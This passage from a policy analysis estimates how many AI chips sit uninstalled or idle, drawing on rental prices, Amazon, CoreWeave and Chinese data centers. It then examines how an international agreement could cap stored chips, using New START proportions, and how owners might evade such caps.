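If this were the only room for new AI chips, chips needing at least 11 gigawatts would be in storage. By Epoch AI's estimates, more than half of all the chips sold since 2022 were sold in the year to September 2025, so that year's chips alone would need at least 15 gigawatts.

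But a count of newly opened capacity leaves out new chips that go into old buildings, where they replace ordinary servers or earlier AI chips. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with what companies were installing. Amazon said in October 2026 that it was installing a chip every 14 seconds. At 1.56 kilowatts each, a year's worth of those chips would draw about 3.5 gigawatts. That was a year later, and Amazon's own chips may draw less power, but Amazon is only one company.

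Market reports don't establish how many chips are in storage. Ed Zitron's Where's Your Ed At cites the real estate firm CBRE, which recorded 2.5 gigawatts of "net absorption" in the main data center markets in 2025. It also cites other reports that put the figure at 0.7 to 2 gigawatts a quarter. Absorption measures how much space tenants take up. It omits most of what hyperscalers build for themselves, and it covers data centers of every kind. Zitron asked for clarification of the method and got no reply.

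Trackers that follow individual sites have trouble with partly finished campuses. In October 2025, Amazon described its Project Rainier campus in Indiana as fully operational when seven of the planned 30 buildings were running. A satellite image of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, in May 2026 would show three finished buildings. According to Zitron's sources, two of them had about 103 megawatts of IT load each, but the third had hardly any equipment in it.

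Estimates of a single site's power can differ by a factor of three. The research firm Cleanview estimates 400 megawatts for the first part of Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin. Zitron calculated 235 megawatts by dividing the announced investment by a typical cost per megawatt, and then at most 117 from a permit application that Epoch AI had found. Some of the difference may come from counting different buildings. For xAI's first Colossus site, Zitron estimates around 300 megawatts and writes that Epoch AI estimates 425.

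The largest tracker, SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model*, follows more than 5,000 facilities through property records, permits, power use, public records requests and frequent satellite images. It is probably the best source for the missing term, but only its customers can see the data. It could still misjudge the split between AI chips and everything else, which outsiders got badly wrong for Microsoft.

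All of these trackers are likely to undercount some kinds of space:

- halls rented inside a shared data center, where the landlord's name is on the permit
- older halls converted to AI without new construction
- small sites, including those of universities and ordinary companies
- sites in countries with few public records

Each omission lowers the measured capacity and so inflates the apparent stock of unpowered chips. Counting a whole campus as open when only part of it is running has the opposite effect.

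### Are most recent purchases sitting unused?

Zitron thinks that Nvidia's growth comes almost entirely from speculative purchases by companies that take years to install the chips. A week after giving his figure of more than $200 billion, he widened it in *Dead Money* (2026) to between $200 billion and $300 billion of Nvidia's sales since 2022. This range covers both chips in warehouses and chips unplugged in data centers. The unplugged chips count as installed, so the amount in storage would be smaller.

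At ServeTheHome's price of $3.7 million per rack, his range corresponds to 54,000 to 81,000 racks, or 3.9 to 5.8 million GPUs. He used $3 million per rack in *The AI Industry Is Lying To You*, published in March on Where's Your Ed At, and that price would raise the top of the range to 100,000 racks and 7.2 million GPUs. That many racks of the current type would need 6.5 to 14 gigawatts, excluding cooling. The power balance neither rules this out nor supports it.

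He also cites a Financial Times report of a Morgan Stanley forecast that more than half of the GPU servers sold between 2026 and 2028 might have nowhere to be plugged in. The forecast assumes that customers keep buying servers they cannot use, and it does not measure how many of the chips already sold are running. The bank's October estimate of the power shortfall, after deducting workarounds, was only about a third.

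He also cites an analyst, Trevor Noren, who had heard from a venture capitalist that some companies were hoarding "colossal amounts" of chips. This account is third-hand and doesn't include any company names.

Normal installation time accounts for much of the stock of uninstalled chips that Zitron describes. If each server took three months to start running, the three largest buyers with available figures would have about $110 billion worth of servers waiting. Adding the other buyers would bring the total closer to the bottom of his range, even if no company hoarded chips and no substation was late. His dollar figure could therefore be nearly right even though his explanation is wrong. If companies took years to install most of their chips, the stock would be far larger than $300 billion, because it would include nearly everything bought since 2025.

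His search for finished data centers also seems to have missed a good deal of capacity. In May he checked Microsoft's announced projects and found that most had barely started. Only the two Fairwater campuses seemed to be partly open, with at most 342 megawatts between them. He acknowledged that Microsoft might not announce every site and that it rents capacity from others, including CoreWeave, which gets 67 percent of its revenue from Microsoft. In the leaked data he later analyzed, Microsoft's AI chips total 1.993 gigawatts, about 0.76 gigawatts more than the AI capacity that outside experts gave for 2024, and he had found less than half of that increase.

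The May article also contains a large arithmetic error. Zitron estimated that the 4 gigawatts Microsoft claimed to have added in two years would power around 284,600 H100s. That works out to 10.4 kilowatts per GPU, which is roughly what an eight-GPU server draws. The correct figure is about 2.3 million H100s.

High rental prices do not prove that few chips are in storage, although people often treat them as proof. Bryant notes that SpaceX is renting out computing capacity at "astronomical rates," but a large stock of stored chips would also push prices up, because chips in a warehouse cannot be rented. High prices do show that owners lose a lot of money on each stored chip and have a strong reason to install it, which is evidence against deliberate hoarding but not against delays in installation.

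Zitron replies that rental rates for the older H100 and A100 chips had been flat or falling for three months. He adds that rates for the newer Blackwell chips may mean little because so few are available to rent. Blackwell chips would be scarce on the rental market if many were in storage, but also if OpenAI and Anthropic had taken nearly all of them, as he suggests elsewhere in the same article.

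Nvidia now warns investors that shortages of land, power, buildings or capital could hurt its results. According to 卜, it has guaranteed $105 billion of OpenAI's lease obligations to help the developer SB Energy build data centers. The guarantee suggests that Nvidia doesn't expect customers to keep buying chips indefinitely if they have nowhere to install them.

### A defensible range

The documented cases are small compared with any of these totals. Perhaps 500,000 of Microsoft's Blackwell chips are unaccounted for. The racks Amazon expected to receive from August to October 2026 held about 214,000 GPUs, many of which probably went straight into use.

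An industry-wide estimate has to rely on waiting times. If the average chip waited one to five months, roughly 1 to 4 million of the 19.3 million chips sold by September 2025, or 5 to 22 percent, were not yet running. For autumn 2026, a month's server purchases by Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon alone come to $37 billion, and a generous upper figure for the whole industry is $200 billion. At $3.7 million per rack, that range equals 0.7 to 3.9 million GPUs. This estimate is inflated because the spending figures include ordinary servers, but it undercounts Google's and Amazon's own chips if they cost less than Nvidia's.

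The two ranges agree mainly because both assume similar waits, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm either one. The strongest claim the evidence supports is a stock of 1 to 4 million chips. The lower half of that range seems more likely, because CoreWeave cut its wait to weeks and Microsoft says it cut its own nearly in half. Some of these chips would be in unpowered halls rather than warehouses. The data do not show how many were waiting because of late power or buildings, since an ordinary three-month wait could account for most of the range.

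## Chips that are installed but idle: rental gluts and China's empty data centers

A chip can also go unused in a data center that has plenty of power, because nobody has work for it. GPU clouds had this problem in 2024, and so did many of the new AI data centers in China. The racks in Amazon's warehouses are unused for nearly the opposite reason, and a limit on stored chips would treat the two cases very differently.

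### How GPU clouds ended up with spare chips in 2024

*$2 H100s*, an essay by Cheah published in the newsletter Latent Space in October 2024, describes how the shortage of H100s turned into a glut. In 2023 startups were desperate for H100s to train their own models. Rents began at about $4.70 an hour per GPU and rose above $8. Some cloud providers had seen GPU rents collapse after earlier cryptocurrency booms, so they pushed customers to commit for three to five years at more than $4 an hour, typically with at least half the money up front. Startups signed because committing moved them to the front of the line.

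Startups that had finished training their models had clusters they no longer needed and years left on their contracts. Many sublet their GPUs through resale markets. They had already spent the money, so they were willing to undercut cloud providers to recover part of it.

Demand for large clusters was shrinking at the same time. Models that anyone could download, such as Meta's Llama 3, had become good enough that many companies adapted one instead of training their own. Adapting a model usually takes at most four servers (32 GPUs), while training even a fairly small one from scratch takes at least 16 servers. Cheah estimated that more than 50 clusters that large existed, but that fewer than 50 teams in the world still needed one. The biggest developers were also leaving cloud providers for their own data centers.

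Many H100s that had been delayed by six months or more in 2023 then reached the market at the same time as the sublet chips. By early 2024, several providers were charging about $2.85 an hour for an H100. By August, customers bidding for a small cluster for a few days or weeks could pay $1 to $2. Cheah calculated that the owner of a new H100 would lose money over five years if it rented for less than $1.65 an hour.

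Cheah's company rents GPUs to run AI models for its customers, so it benefits from low rents. But the prices in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell too.

| H100 rent per hour | Composite index | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| First quarter of 2024 | $5.78 | $2.50–3.10 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
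| Third quarter of 2024 | $4.44 | $2.15–2.45 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

The composite is higher than Cheah's figures because it gives extra weight to the hyperscalers, which charge more. The contract column comes from a survey of buyers and sellers and is closer to what most renters pay. Between the first and last quarters of 2024, the composite fell 32 percent and the midpoint of the contract range fell about 29 percent. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) still considered it a buyers' market in March 2025.

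None of these figures measures how many GPUs were idle. An owner who has already paid for a chip will rent it out for anything above its running costs, so a glut first lowers rental prices, and the lower prices bring some of the spare chips back into use. Cheah writes that many small clusters were underused but doesn't give a number.

### China's unused data centers

In March 2025, Caiwei Chen of MIT Technology Review reported that many of China's new AI data centers were empty. Local governments, state-backed companies and real estate speculators had launched more than 500 AI data center projects in 2023 and 2024, and over 150 were in operation, according to EMARKETER's *From boom to bust*. Up to 80 percent of the new computing resources were reportedly unused.

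The 80 percent figure is less reliable than its wide circulation suggests. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) attributes it to Chinese news outlets, so Chen did not measure it herself. Her sources, who included contractors, project managers and an executive at a GPU server company, could describe what they had seen but not survey the country. The figure is also a maximum, since it was reported as "up to" 80 percent. The total capacity of China's data centers was uncertain too. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) found in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of it differed by a factor of 15.

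China's state planning agency set a goal of getting at least 60 percent of the country's data centers online by the end of the year, according to Sixth Tone. This suggests that most of them were not already busy and that the government saw this as a problem.

Location was one reason for the surplus. Many developers had built in remote regions, where power was cheap. Remote sites are fine for training, when no user is waiting for a reply, but much worse for inference (running finished models for users), because distance delays every answer. When demand shifted toward inference, these data centers were too far from their potential customers.

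The other reason was the hardware. Sixth Tone describes companies racing in spring 2023 to stockpile as many AI chips as they could and build data centers to house them. Chips bought in a hurry don't necessarily suit later customers. In July 2026, *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) reported that some of China's installed low-end and mid-range chips were still underused because of incompatible software, inadequate scheduling and poor matching of customers to available chips.

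Advanced chips, however, had become scarce. In the first half of 2026, the black-market price in China of Nvidia chips under U.S. export restrictions more than doubled, according to a Financial Times report cited in IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026*. At a Shanghai conference in November, Xie Rendong of Tencent's financial cloud business said that demand for computing power was growing three times faster than supply. His company sells it, but another speaker, Zheng Zheng of the network company Shanghai Science and Technology Network Communication, also described shortages. Zheng said that chips were fully booked at peak hours and idle at others, and that places with cheap power lacked customers while places with customers lacked power, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*.

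Everlyn and colleagues reject the common belief that China's data centers are empty. They count more than 24 gigawatts of capacity in China, compared with 56 in the United States, and say that AI data centers are filling remarkably fast. Yet they also report high vacancy rates. Much of the industry grew by renting space to small customers, which left it with too much general space and too little for AI.

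A vacancy rate measures unrented space, so a vacant hall may contain no chips. China has the reverse of Amazon's problem, because its developers routinely finish a 100-megawatt data center in under a year but export controls limit the chips they can put in it. Fortune (2025) reported that the technology analyst Rui Ma returned from a tour of China's AI industry convinced that the country had solved the problem of powering data centers. Ma is not an energy expert, and Zheng's remark shows that power is still short in some cities. But a buyer in China has less reason than Amazon to keep an advanced chip in storage. No one has published a count of stored chips in China, and some of the stockpile from 2023 may never have been unpacked.

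### Rents recover while racks wait

American rental prices began to recover in late 2025. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the typical one-year contract for an H100 rose 38 percent, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Latent Space, which had published Cheah's essay, acknowledged in *H100 prices are melting UP* that the slump "did not last."

SemiAnalysis attributes the recovery mainly to AI agents, which work through long tasks and use far more computing power than a chatbot, and to image and video generation. Supply also suffered. Memory prices soared, server makers raised their own prices by even more than the extra cost, and some GPU clouds postponed or abandoned new clusters. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or the similar H200s, half the providers it asked had none. Nearly everything due to open before August or September 2026 already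 had a customer. Tenants were subletting again, this time because their GPUs were so sought after. (SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps AI companies find GPUs, so it had commercial reasons to publicize a shortage.)

The composite index barely changed during this recovery, falling from $2.84 to $2.80. SemiAnalysis explains that clouds renting GPUs by the hour tend to hold prices fixed for long periods while the share of GPUs in use rises or falls. By February 2026 hourly H100 rentals were sold out, but an inspector who watched only posted prices would have missed the disappearance of the idle chips.

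Rents for the newer B200, a Blackwell chip, rose too. A spot index from the data company Silicon Data, which excludes the hyperscalers, stood at $6.01 an hour in mid-October 2026, according to 华尔街见闻. That was 40 percent above the January low of $4.29 and close to the record of $6.11 set in March. At the time, Amazon was holding finished racks in warehouses.

钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* cites Silicon Data figures showing that B200 spot rents were 28 percent higher in November than in May. If the November rent was close to October's, the May rent was about $4.70, so rents must have fallen by nearly a quarter between March and May before recovering.

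### Why stored chips don't lower rents

Nobody can rent a chip in a warehouse, so stored chips do nothing to ease a shortage.

Suppose a market has 100,000 powered GPUs, customers who want 110,000, and another 50,000 GPUs in warehouses. The stored GPUs can't be rented, so customers bid against each other for the 100,000 and rents rise. If the owners then get power for the stored GPUs, the supply grows to 150,000, and 40,000 GPUs sit idle unless lower rents attract new customers. A similar shift from shortage to glut happened in 2024, when the delayed H100s arrived all at once.

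Stored chips could affect long-term rental rates before spot rates, because a two-year lease signed today covers months when those chips should be running. Silicon Data's figures are consistent with this. Between May and November, spot rents for the B200 rose 28 percent, 12-month rates rose 22 percent, and 24-month rates rose 14 percent. Customers apparently expected the shortage to ease, though they may have been anticipating Nvidia's next generation of chips rather than the installation of stored ones.

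By the end of November there were signs of another glut. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reported that the prices AI companies charge their users had plunged even as GPU rents rose, and that business spending on AI had slowed sharply. *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) said that Anthropic was returning rented chips and that SpaceX had cut its Blackwell rents by nearly 30 percent. GPU brokers told The Information that some startups were quietly trying to rent out servers they had overcommitted to (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). The 2024 slump began with startups renting out spare servers in the same way, but the evidence for a new one is a handful of anecdotes, and B200 rents had not yet fallen by November.

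### What a cap on stored chips would miss

Weak demand mostly leaves chips idle in data centers, while late power and late buildings leave them in storage.

| | Idle chips | Stored chips |
|---|---|---|
| Usual cause | Too few customers, or chips that don't suit them | Late power or buildings |
| Rents at the time | Usually low | Can be high |
| Examples | GPU clouds in 2024, remote Chinese sites | Amazon in 2026 |
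| What it takes to use them | Work to run | Installation and power |
| Counted under a cap on stored chips | No | Yes |

A cap on stored chips would therefore not have covered the 2024 glut or China's idle data centers. This gap matters because installed idle chips can be put to use faster than stored ones. If 80 percent of a country's installed chips were idle, it could increase its working chips fivefold without moving any racks. A cap on installed chips would still limit how many the country had, but inspectors would get hardly any warning that the idle ones were starting up.

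Zheng has proposed separately measuring how many chips are in racks, how many the operator has assigned to a customer, and how many are doing useful work. The first count is enough to enforce a cap on stored chips. To find idle chips, inspectors would need the other two counts, which require access to the operator's records.

Weak demand could also add to the stock of uninstalled chips. Cheah suspects that some startups had paid for H100s in advance and no longer needed them by the time they arrived. An owner in that position might leave the chips in their crates to save the cost of installing them.

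Chips mounted in a hall before its power arrives are harder to classify. They count as installed, but they are waiting for power, like the racks in Amazon's warehouses. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which it built for Anthropic and filled with its own Trainium2 chips, may have had such chips in late 2025. The best public record, Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, neither confirms nor rules this out.

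| Date | Buildings running | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| October 17, 2025 | 1–7 | 398 MW |
| December 23, 2025 | 1–11 | 626 MW |
| March 23, 2026 | 1–16 | 910 MW |
| October 19, 2026 | 1–18 | 1,037 MW |

The October 2025 row is the best supported, because the head of AWS said in an interview that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were already running in Indiana. Epoch AI's estimates imply roughly 785,000 by late December. Amazon had said it expected Anthropic's Claude models to be on more than 1 million of these chips by the end of the year. Anyone who assumed that all of them were in New Carlisle would conclude that over 200,000 were there without power.

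That assumption is wrong. Amazon describes the project as spread across multiple data centers, and *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that it also had sites in Pennsylvania and Mississippi, which could account for the difference.

Amazon could nevertheless have installed some chips before the power was on. Most of Epoch AI's dates rest on satellite images, which don't show whether there are racks inside. Building 16 had its roof by late September 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that buildings 12 to 16 were running by March 23. If Amazon had filled all five before they had power, about 360,000 chips would have been unable to compute, and none would have counted as stored. Some of the five buildings' backup generators still looked unfinished in February, but a building can draw power from the grid without them. Meter readings would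 show when the buildings began using large amounts of electricity, but only a visit or a dated installation record could show how long the racks had been there by then.

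## How large a limit on stored chips would have to be

A limit on stored chips has to allow for the chips that normally wait to be installed and the extra ones that accumulate when something goes wrong. The proposals for AI agreements don't calculate how large that allowance should be, so the estimates below are this report's own. They combine published figures with simple assumptions, and better data on waiting times could change them substantially.

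### Borrowing New START's proportion

New START limited each country to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The difference is 12.5 percent of the larger limit, and it is the closest thing to a figure that two governments have negotiated for strategic hardware out of service. Under the same proportion, a country with one million chips could keep 125,000 in storage. The difference was not an allowance for stored missiles, though, and according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the 800 also had to cover test launchers and bombers.

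In a growing fleet, even a short wait brings storage up to the 12.5 percent allowance. The growing-fleet formula gives the longest average wait that stays within it.

| Growth of the fleet | Longest wait that stays within 12.5% |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months (computing power, average since 2022) | 1.3 months |
| Doubles every 9 months (computing power, recent) | 1.7 months |
| Doubles every 14 months (number of chips, late 2025) | 2.7 months |
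| No growth, every chip replaced after 5 years | 7.5 months |

The first row uses Epoch AI's estimate that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. A three-month wait, like CoreWeave's before it sped up, breaks the limit in each of the first three rows.

The proportion suits missiles better because the two governments were shrinking their forces and had few new missiles waiting to go into service.

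### A fleet that has stopped growing

If an agreement also capped the total number of chips, the limit on stored chips could be lower than the boom years suggest, because a country at its cap could buy only replacements. If each chip lasted five years, a country with a million chips would replace one sixtieth of them, or about 16,700, every month. With a five-month wait, about 83,000 chips would be in storage, or 8 percent of the country's total. A three-month wait would leave 5 percent in storage, and a one-month wait less than 2 percent.

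The five-year life is uncertain. Epoch AI writes that AI hardware generally lasts several years and that the exact figure is controversial. A five-month wait would leave 14 percent of chips in storage if they lasted three years and 6 percent if they lasted seven.

Recent rental prices support the longer estimate of chip life. CoreWeave's management said older GPUs were renting for 30 to 50 percent more than in the previous quarter, according to Global Data Center Hub's report on the company's third quarter of 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026). These included chips from Hopper, the H100's generation, and Ampere, the one before it. Owners have less reason to scrap chips when rents are rising. A cap on the number of chips would encourage earlier replacement, though, because owners could then gain computing power only by swapping slow chips for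 faster ones.

Capping stored chips by number would also understate how much computing power is in storage. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that performance per chip in the leading systems improved by a factor of 1.6 a year. If that continued in a fleet with a fixed number of chips, the newest 8 percent would hold about 20 percent of the computing power, and a country could store all of them within a limit of 10 percent by number. Setting both the total and the sub-limit in H100-equivalents would avoid this.

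A country that stopped expanding its fleet would need time to install the chips it had in storage. If the fleet had been doubling every nine months and chips waited five months to be installed, 32 percent of its computing power would be in storage on the day growth stopped. Those chips would be in use five months later if buildings kept opening. A long-run limit of 10 percent would put the country in violation on the first day, so the limit would have to start near a third and come down over perhaps a year. The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (New START) allowed seven years to reach its limits, which is longer than the assumed working life of a chip.

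The 8 percent is an average over the five years after the freeze, and the stored share would be much higher by the end of that period. Most chips in a fast-growing fleet are new, so few would need replacing at first. If the fleet had doubled every nine months for five years before the freeze, about 1.5 percent of its computing power would retire in the first year after it and about 60 percent in the fifth. At the end of the fifth year, owners would be replacing chips as fast as they had bought them at the height of the boom, and the stored share would return to 32 percent. Owners could lower this peak by retiring some chips early and others late, but an agreement would have to give them a reason to do so.

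### What one late site adds

The second part of the allowance is for accidents, most obviously a large data center opening late. The number of chips this leaves in storage depends on how many the site was built to hold.

Epoch AI estimates that at peak operation a data center draws 1.4 times as much power as its computing equipment, which draws 1.14 times as much as the servers alone. A one-gigawatt data center can therefore supply about 627 megawatts to its servers. Patel puts a current Nvidia rack's power draw at 120 to 140 kilowatts, so the site could run between 4,500 and 5,200 racks, or 320,000 to 380,000 GPUs. The middle of that range, 350,000 GPUs, would cost about $18 billion at ServeTheHome's price of $3.7 million per rack.

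The number of chips per gigawatt varies widely by type. The computing equipment for the 500,000 Trainium2 chips that Amazon had running in Indiana in October 2025 drew about 398 megawatts. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site would hold roughly 900,000 of them. The same late substation could therefore leave 350,000 or 900,000 chips uninstalled, depending on the type, which is another reason to count computing power rather than chips. Epoch AI puts the New Carlisle campus at about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts, or around 640,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt.

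Blocks of this size are realistic. In its list of large data centers, Epoch AI expected the developer QTS's campus in Cedar Rapids to grow from zero H100-equivalents in May 2026 to about 990,000 in November.

If such a site is delayed by six months after the hardware has arrived, all 350,000 GPUs stay in storage. A longer delay would add to that number only if more GPUs were on the way. A buyer who learns of the delay early enough to postpone half of the deliveries would have 175,000 to store. Assuming the GPUs lose value evenly over five years, all 350,000 would lose about $1.8 billion in six months.

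How much this matters depends on the size of the owner.

| Owner | Fleet | A late one-gigawatt site, as a share of all its chips | Measured in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, end of 2025 | 5 million H100-equivalents | 13% | Computing power |
| Microsoft, mid-2026 | 2.2 million chips in operation | 14% | Number of chips |
| CoreWeave, autumn 2026 | 1.7 GW running | 37% | Electricity |
| CoreWeave, autumn 2025 | 0.59 GW running | 63% | Electricity |

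The figure for Google's fleet comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which puts it at roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power. Even with a fleet that large, the chips held for one late site would use up the whole New START proportion, leaving no room for chips Google stores for ordinary reasons. Google's fleet has grown since that estimate, so the late site's share of it would be lower now. CoreWeave's 2025 figure comes from its *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). If the megawatts in that figure cover only computing equipment and not cooling, the last two shares fall to about 30 and 55 percent.

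CoreWeave's actual sites are smaller than a gigawatt, but a delay to part of one site could still have put the company over a 12.5 percent limit. Epoch AI estimated that the Denton site, which had missed its target, had 40,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and 130,000 two months later. At New Carlisle's ratio of power to chips, the added 90,000 would need about 140 megawatts. If they had been waiting for power while CoreWeave had 590 megawatts running, they would have made up nearly a fifth of its chips.

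### Small owners and shared delays

An owner with many sites can store a smaller share of its new chips, because the sites are seldom all late in the same year. Sightline recorded 26 percent of capacity as late in 2025. If each site has a one in four chance of opening late, independently of the others, an owner opening 20 equal sites in a year would expect five to be late. Storage for eight sites' chips, or 40 percent of its new hardware, would be enough in 96 years out of 100. An owner opening two sites would need room for both sites' chips to be equally safe, since both would be late in about one year in 16.

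This matters more if the limit applies to each company. Epoch AI finds that five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Many smaller owners held the other 29 percent, and a percentage that suited Google would be too tight for most of them. A national limit would let a country's companies share unused allowance, but its government would have to decide which companies could use it.

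Delays are not independent, however. The two empty buildings in Santa Clara were waiting for the same utility upgrade. When CoreWeave reported its own delays in November 2025, management blamed an outside developer and described a shortage of powered shells across the industry, according to Alpha Spread. If each of five substations served four of the 20 sites and had a one in four chance of being late, the owner would need room for 12 sites' chips instead of eight to be covered in at least 95 years out of 100. If all 20 sites depended on one transmission line, the owner would need room for all 20 sites' chips. Sharing a national limit therefore helps less than it would if delays were independent, especially in a country that has put many of its data centers in one region.

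Small owners also have larger swings for their size in ordinary times. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave took some deliveries earlier than planned and spent $14.5 billion, about $2 billion more than the midpoint of its forecast. It did not raise its forecast for how much power it would have running at year-end. If the extra $2 billion all went on racks, it bought about 39,000 GPUs, which need around 110 megawatts, or 6 to 7 percent of the power the company was running. CoreWeave may have installed them within weeks, since it still planned to add about 150 megawatts by December. A swing like this would show up in a monthly count but not in year-end accounts.

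### The two parts together

The stored-chip allowance for a country at its cap depends on how it replaces its chips. Suppose one country has five million chips and another has one million, in data centers that hold 350,000 each. The large country has about 14 data centers and the small one about three. Both replace their chips every five years, and new chips wait five months to be installed.

| | Five million chips | One million chips |
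|---|---|---|
| Average stored stock | 417,000 (8%) | 83,000 (8%) |
| Stock while one refitted site is six months late | About 767,000 (15%) | 350,000 (35%) |

The large country refits a site about every four months, which keeps its ordinary stock fairly steady. Chips held for a late site add to that stock. With a three-month wait, the total would be 600,000 chips, or 12 percent, just within the New START proportion.

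The small country refits one site every 21 months. Its storage is empty for most of that time, and then all the chips for the next site arrive. The stock reaches 35 percent even when the refit is on schedule, and a delay keeps it there longer but does not raise it. The country could lower this peak by refitting one hall at a time, but the site would then run mixed hardware. Otherwise, it would need a percentage limit more than twice the large country's.

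### A shock unrelated to power

New export restrictions, as well as late buildings, can suddenly create a stock of chips. On April 9, 2025, the U.S. government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market under earlier export rules. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth (NVIDIA, 2025). It took a $4.5 billion charge for excess inventory and for purchases it had committed to. Nvidia had at first expected to write off $5.5 billion but saved about $1 billion by reusing materials, its finance chief said (Fortune, 2025).

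According to VectorShift's copy of the earnings call, Nvidia said that the H20 had no market outside China and that the rule came without a grace period for selling the inventory. Fortune adds that buyers elsewhere would choose something better, and that selling the H20 at a deep discount might have taken sales from Nvidia's better products.

H20 sales would otherwise have been about $7.1 billion that quarter, so the charge equaled nearly two months of sales. It can't be converted precisely into a number of chips, because it includes commitments to suppliers as well as finished hardware and values both at cost.

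Nvidia owned this inventory, so a limit on buyers' stored chips would not have covered it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also leaves out chipmakers' unsold inventory. But a similar order could also affect chips that a buyer had already received, such as by barring them from the data center they were meant for. Nobody could then predict from a construction schedule when those chips might be used. The rules can also change back. By April 2026, Nvidia was preparing to export the more advanced H200 to China.

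An AI agreement would probably cause shocks of this kind. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require approval before chips move to a new site. An owner whose application failed would be left with chips it had ordered in good faith, perhaps a year earlier. Any limit needs a way to deal with chips that the agreement strands, such as selling them to a country with room under its cap or destroying them under inspection.

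### Four ways to write the limit

The same two countries can be used to compare four possible rules. The comparison covers whether an honest owner can get through a six-month delay without breaking each rule, and how large a reserve a dishonest owner could build while following it.

| Rule | Honest owner with a late site | Owner building a reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed count: 350,000 stored chips per country | Small country complies; large one is over the limit before anything goes wrong | Small country can hold back 35% of its fleet |
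| Share: 16% of the fleet | Large country complies; small one is 190,000 over | Either can hold back 16% permanently |
| Maximum time: 12 months per chip | Both comply, after 11 months' wait | About 20% of the fleet, or more by swapping chips |
| 10% limit plus a declared temporary excess | Both comply if they declare the late site | 10%, plus whatever it can pass off as a delay |

**A fixed count** is the simplest limit to check, and START I used one for the spare missiles of mobile launchers. But it doesn't account for the size of a country's fleet. The large country's ordinary stock of 417,000 chips would exceed the limit. The small country could hold back 350,000 chips and later raise its working fleet from 650,000 to a million, an increase of 54 percent. A separate count for each country would solve this, but countries would have to negotiate the counts and revise them as fleets changed.

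A limit set as **a share of the fleet** scales with the fleet's size. With 16 percent of its chips in storage, either country could increase its working chips by at most 19 percent. The small country could not refit a whole site at once, so it would have to refit in stages or, if the limit counted only chips it owned, leave the new chips with its suppliers.

Equal percentage limits also allow very unequal reserves. Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz, in work listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, estimate from customs data that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. If both could store 16 percent, the American allowance would be 11.5 percent of the world's computing power, more than China's entire fleet. Chinese negotiators would be unlikely to accept that. A percentage limit also gives owners a reason to leave obsolete chips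 in their racks, because a larger fleet permits a larger stock.

**A maximum storage time** would apply equally to large and small owners. Chips that normally wait five months would wait 11 if they were delayed by another six, so a 12-month limit would be long enough in both countries, while a six-month limit would be too short in either. New START set a precedent for time limits on movable weapons by limiting transit to 30 days, though it did not limit time in storage.

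A limit on how long chips can be stored also limits the stock, by Little's law. A country that replaced a sixtieth of its fleet each month and stored every new chip for the full 12 months would have 20 percent of its fleet in storage. The rule would be very weak during a boom, because a country whose fleet doubled every nine months could store every new chip for just as long and have 60 percent of its fleet in storage.

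An owner could also avoid the 12-month limit by swapping chips. Before a stored chip reached the limit, a crew could install it and store a working chip in its place. To keep 300,000 chips in reserve, an owner would have to swap 25,000 a month, or about 350 racks, which would take four days at the pace Amazon announced in October 2026. Counting the total time each chip had spent in storage over its life would make swapping harder, since every chip would eventually use up its 12 months. This would require a record for each serial number, as in the register that Scher and colleagues propose.

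**A limit with a declared excess** would be based on the ordinary stock, with exceptions for delays. Under a 10 percent limit, the large country could store 500,000 chips and the small one 100,000. When a site ran late, its government would name the site, list the serial numbers of the chips meant for it and give a new opening date. The large country would declare an excess of about 267,000 chips and the small one 250,000. Permission to store the excess would lapse when the site opened or after a fixed period, and the owner would then have to install the chips elsewhere, sell them or destroy them.

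Article VIII of New START is a loose precedent. It required a party that expected its own actions to look ambiguous to take measures to reassure the other, which could include advance notice of a deployment or of higher readiness. The AI version would go further by letting a party exceed a limit, which Article VIII did not allow.

To get this flexibility, honest owners would have to make declarations that would reveal to competitors and customers which site was late. The inspectors could keep the declarations confidential, but a government might still hesitate to tell a rival where $18 billion worth of idle chips was stored.

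A dishonest owner would need a believable delay, and could create one by starting a building and never finishing it. At Digital Realty's prices, a bare shell for one gigawatt would cost about $3 billion, which adds only a sixth to the cost of the chips. Finishing almost everything but postponing the last transformer would be more convincing, and would also leave the site close to ready. Inspectors could check equipment orders and talk to the utility, and the agreement could refuse a second extension for the same site. These measures wouldn't expose a single well-prepared deception, but inspectors would still see and count the stored chips, and the owner could hold them only temporarily.

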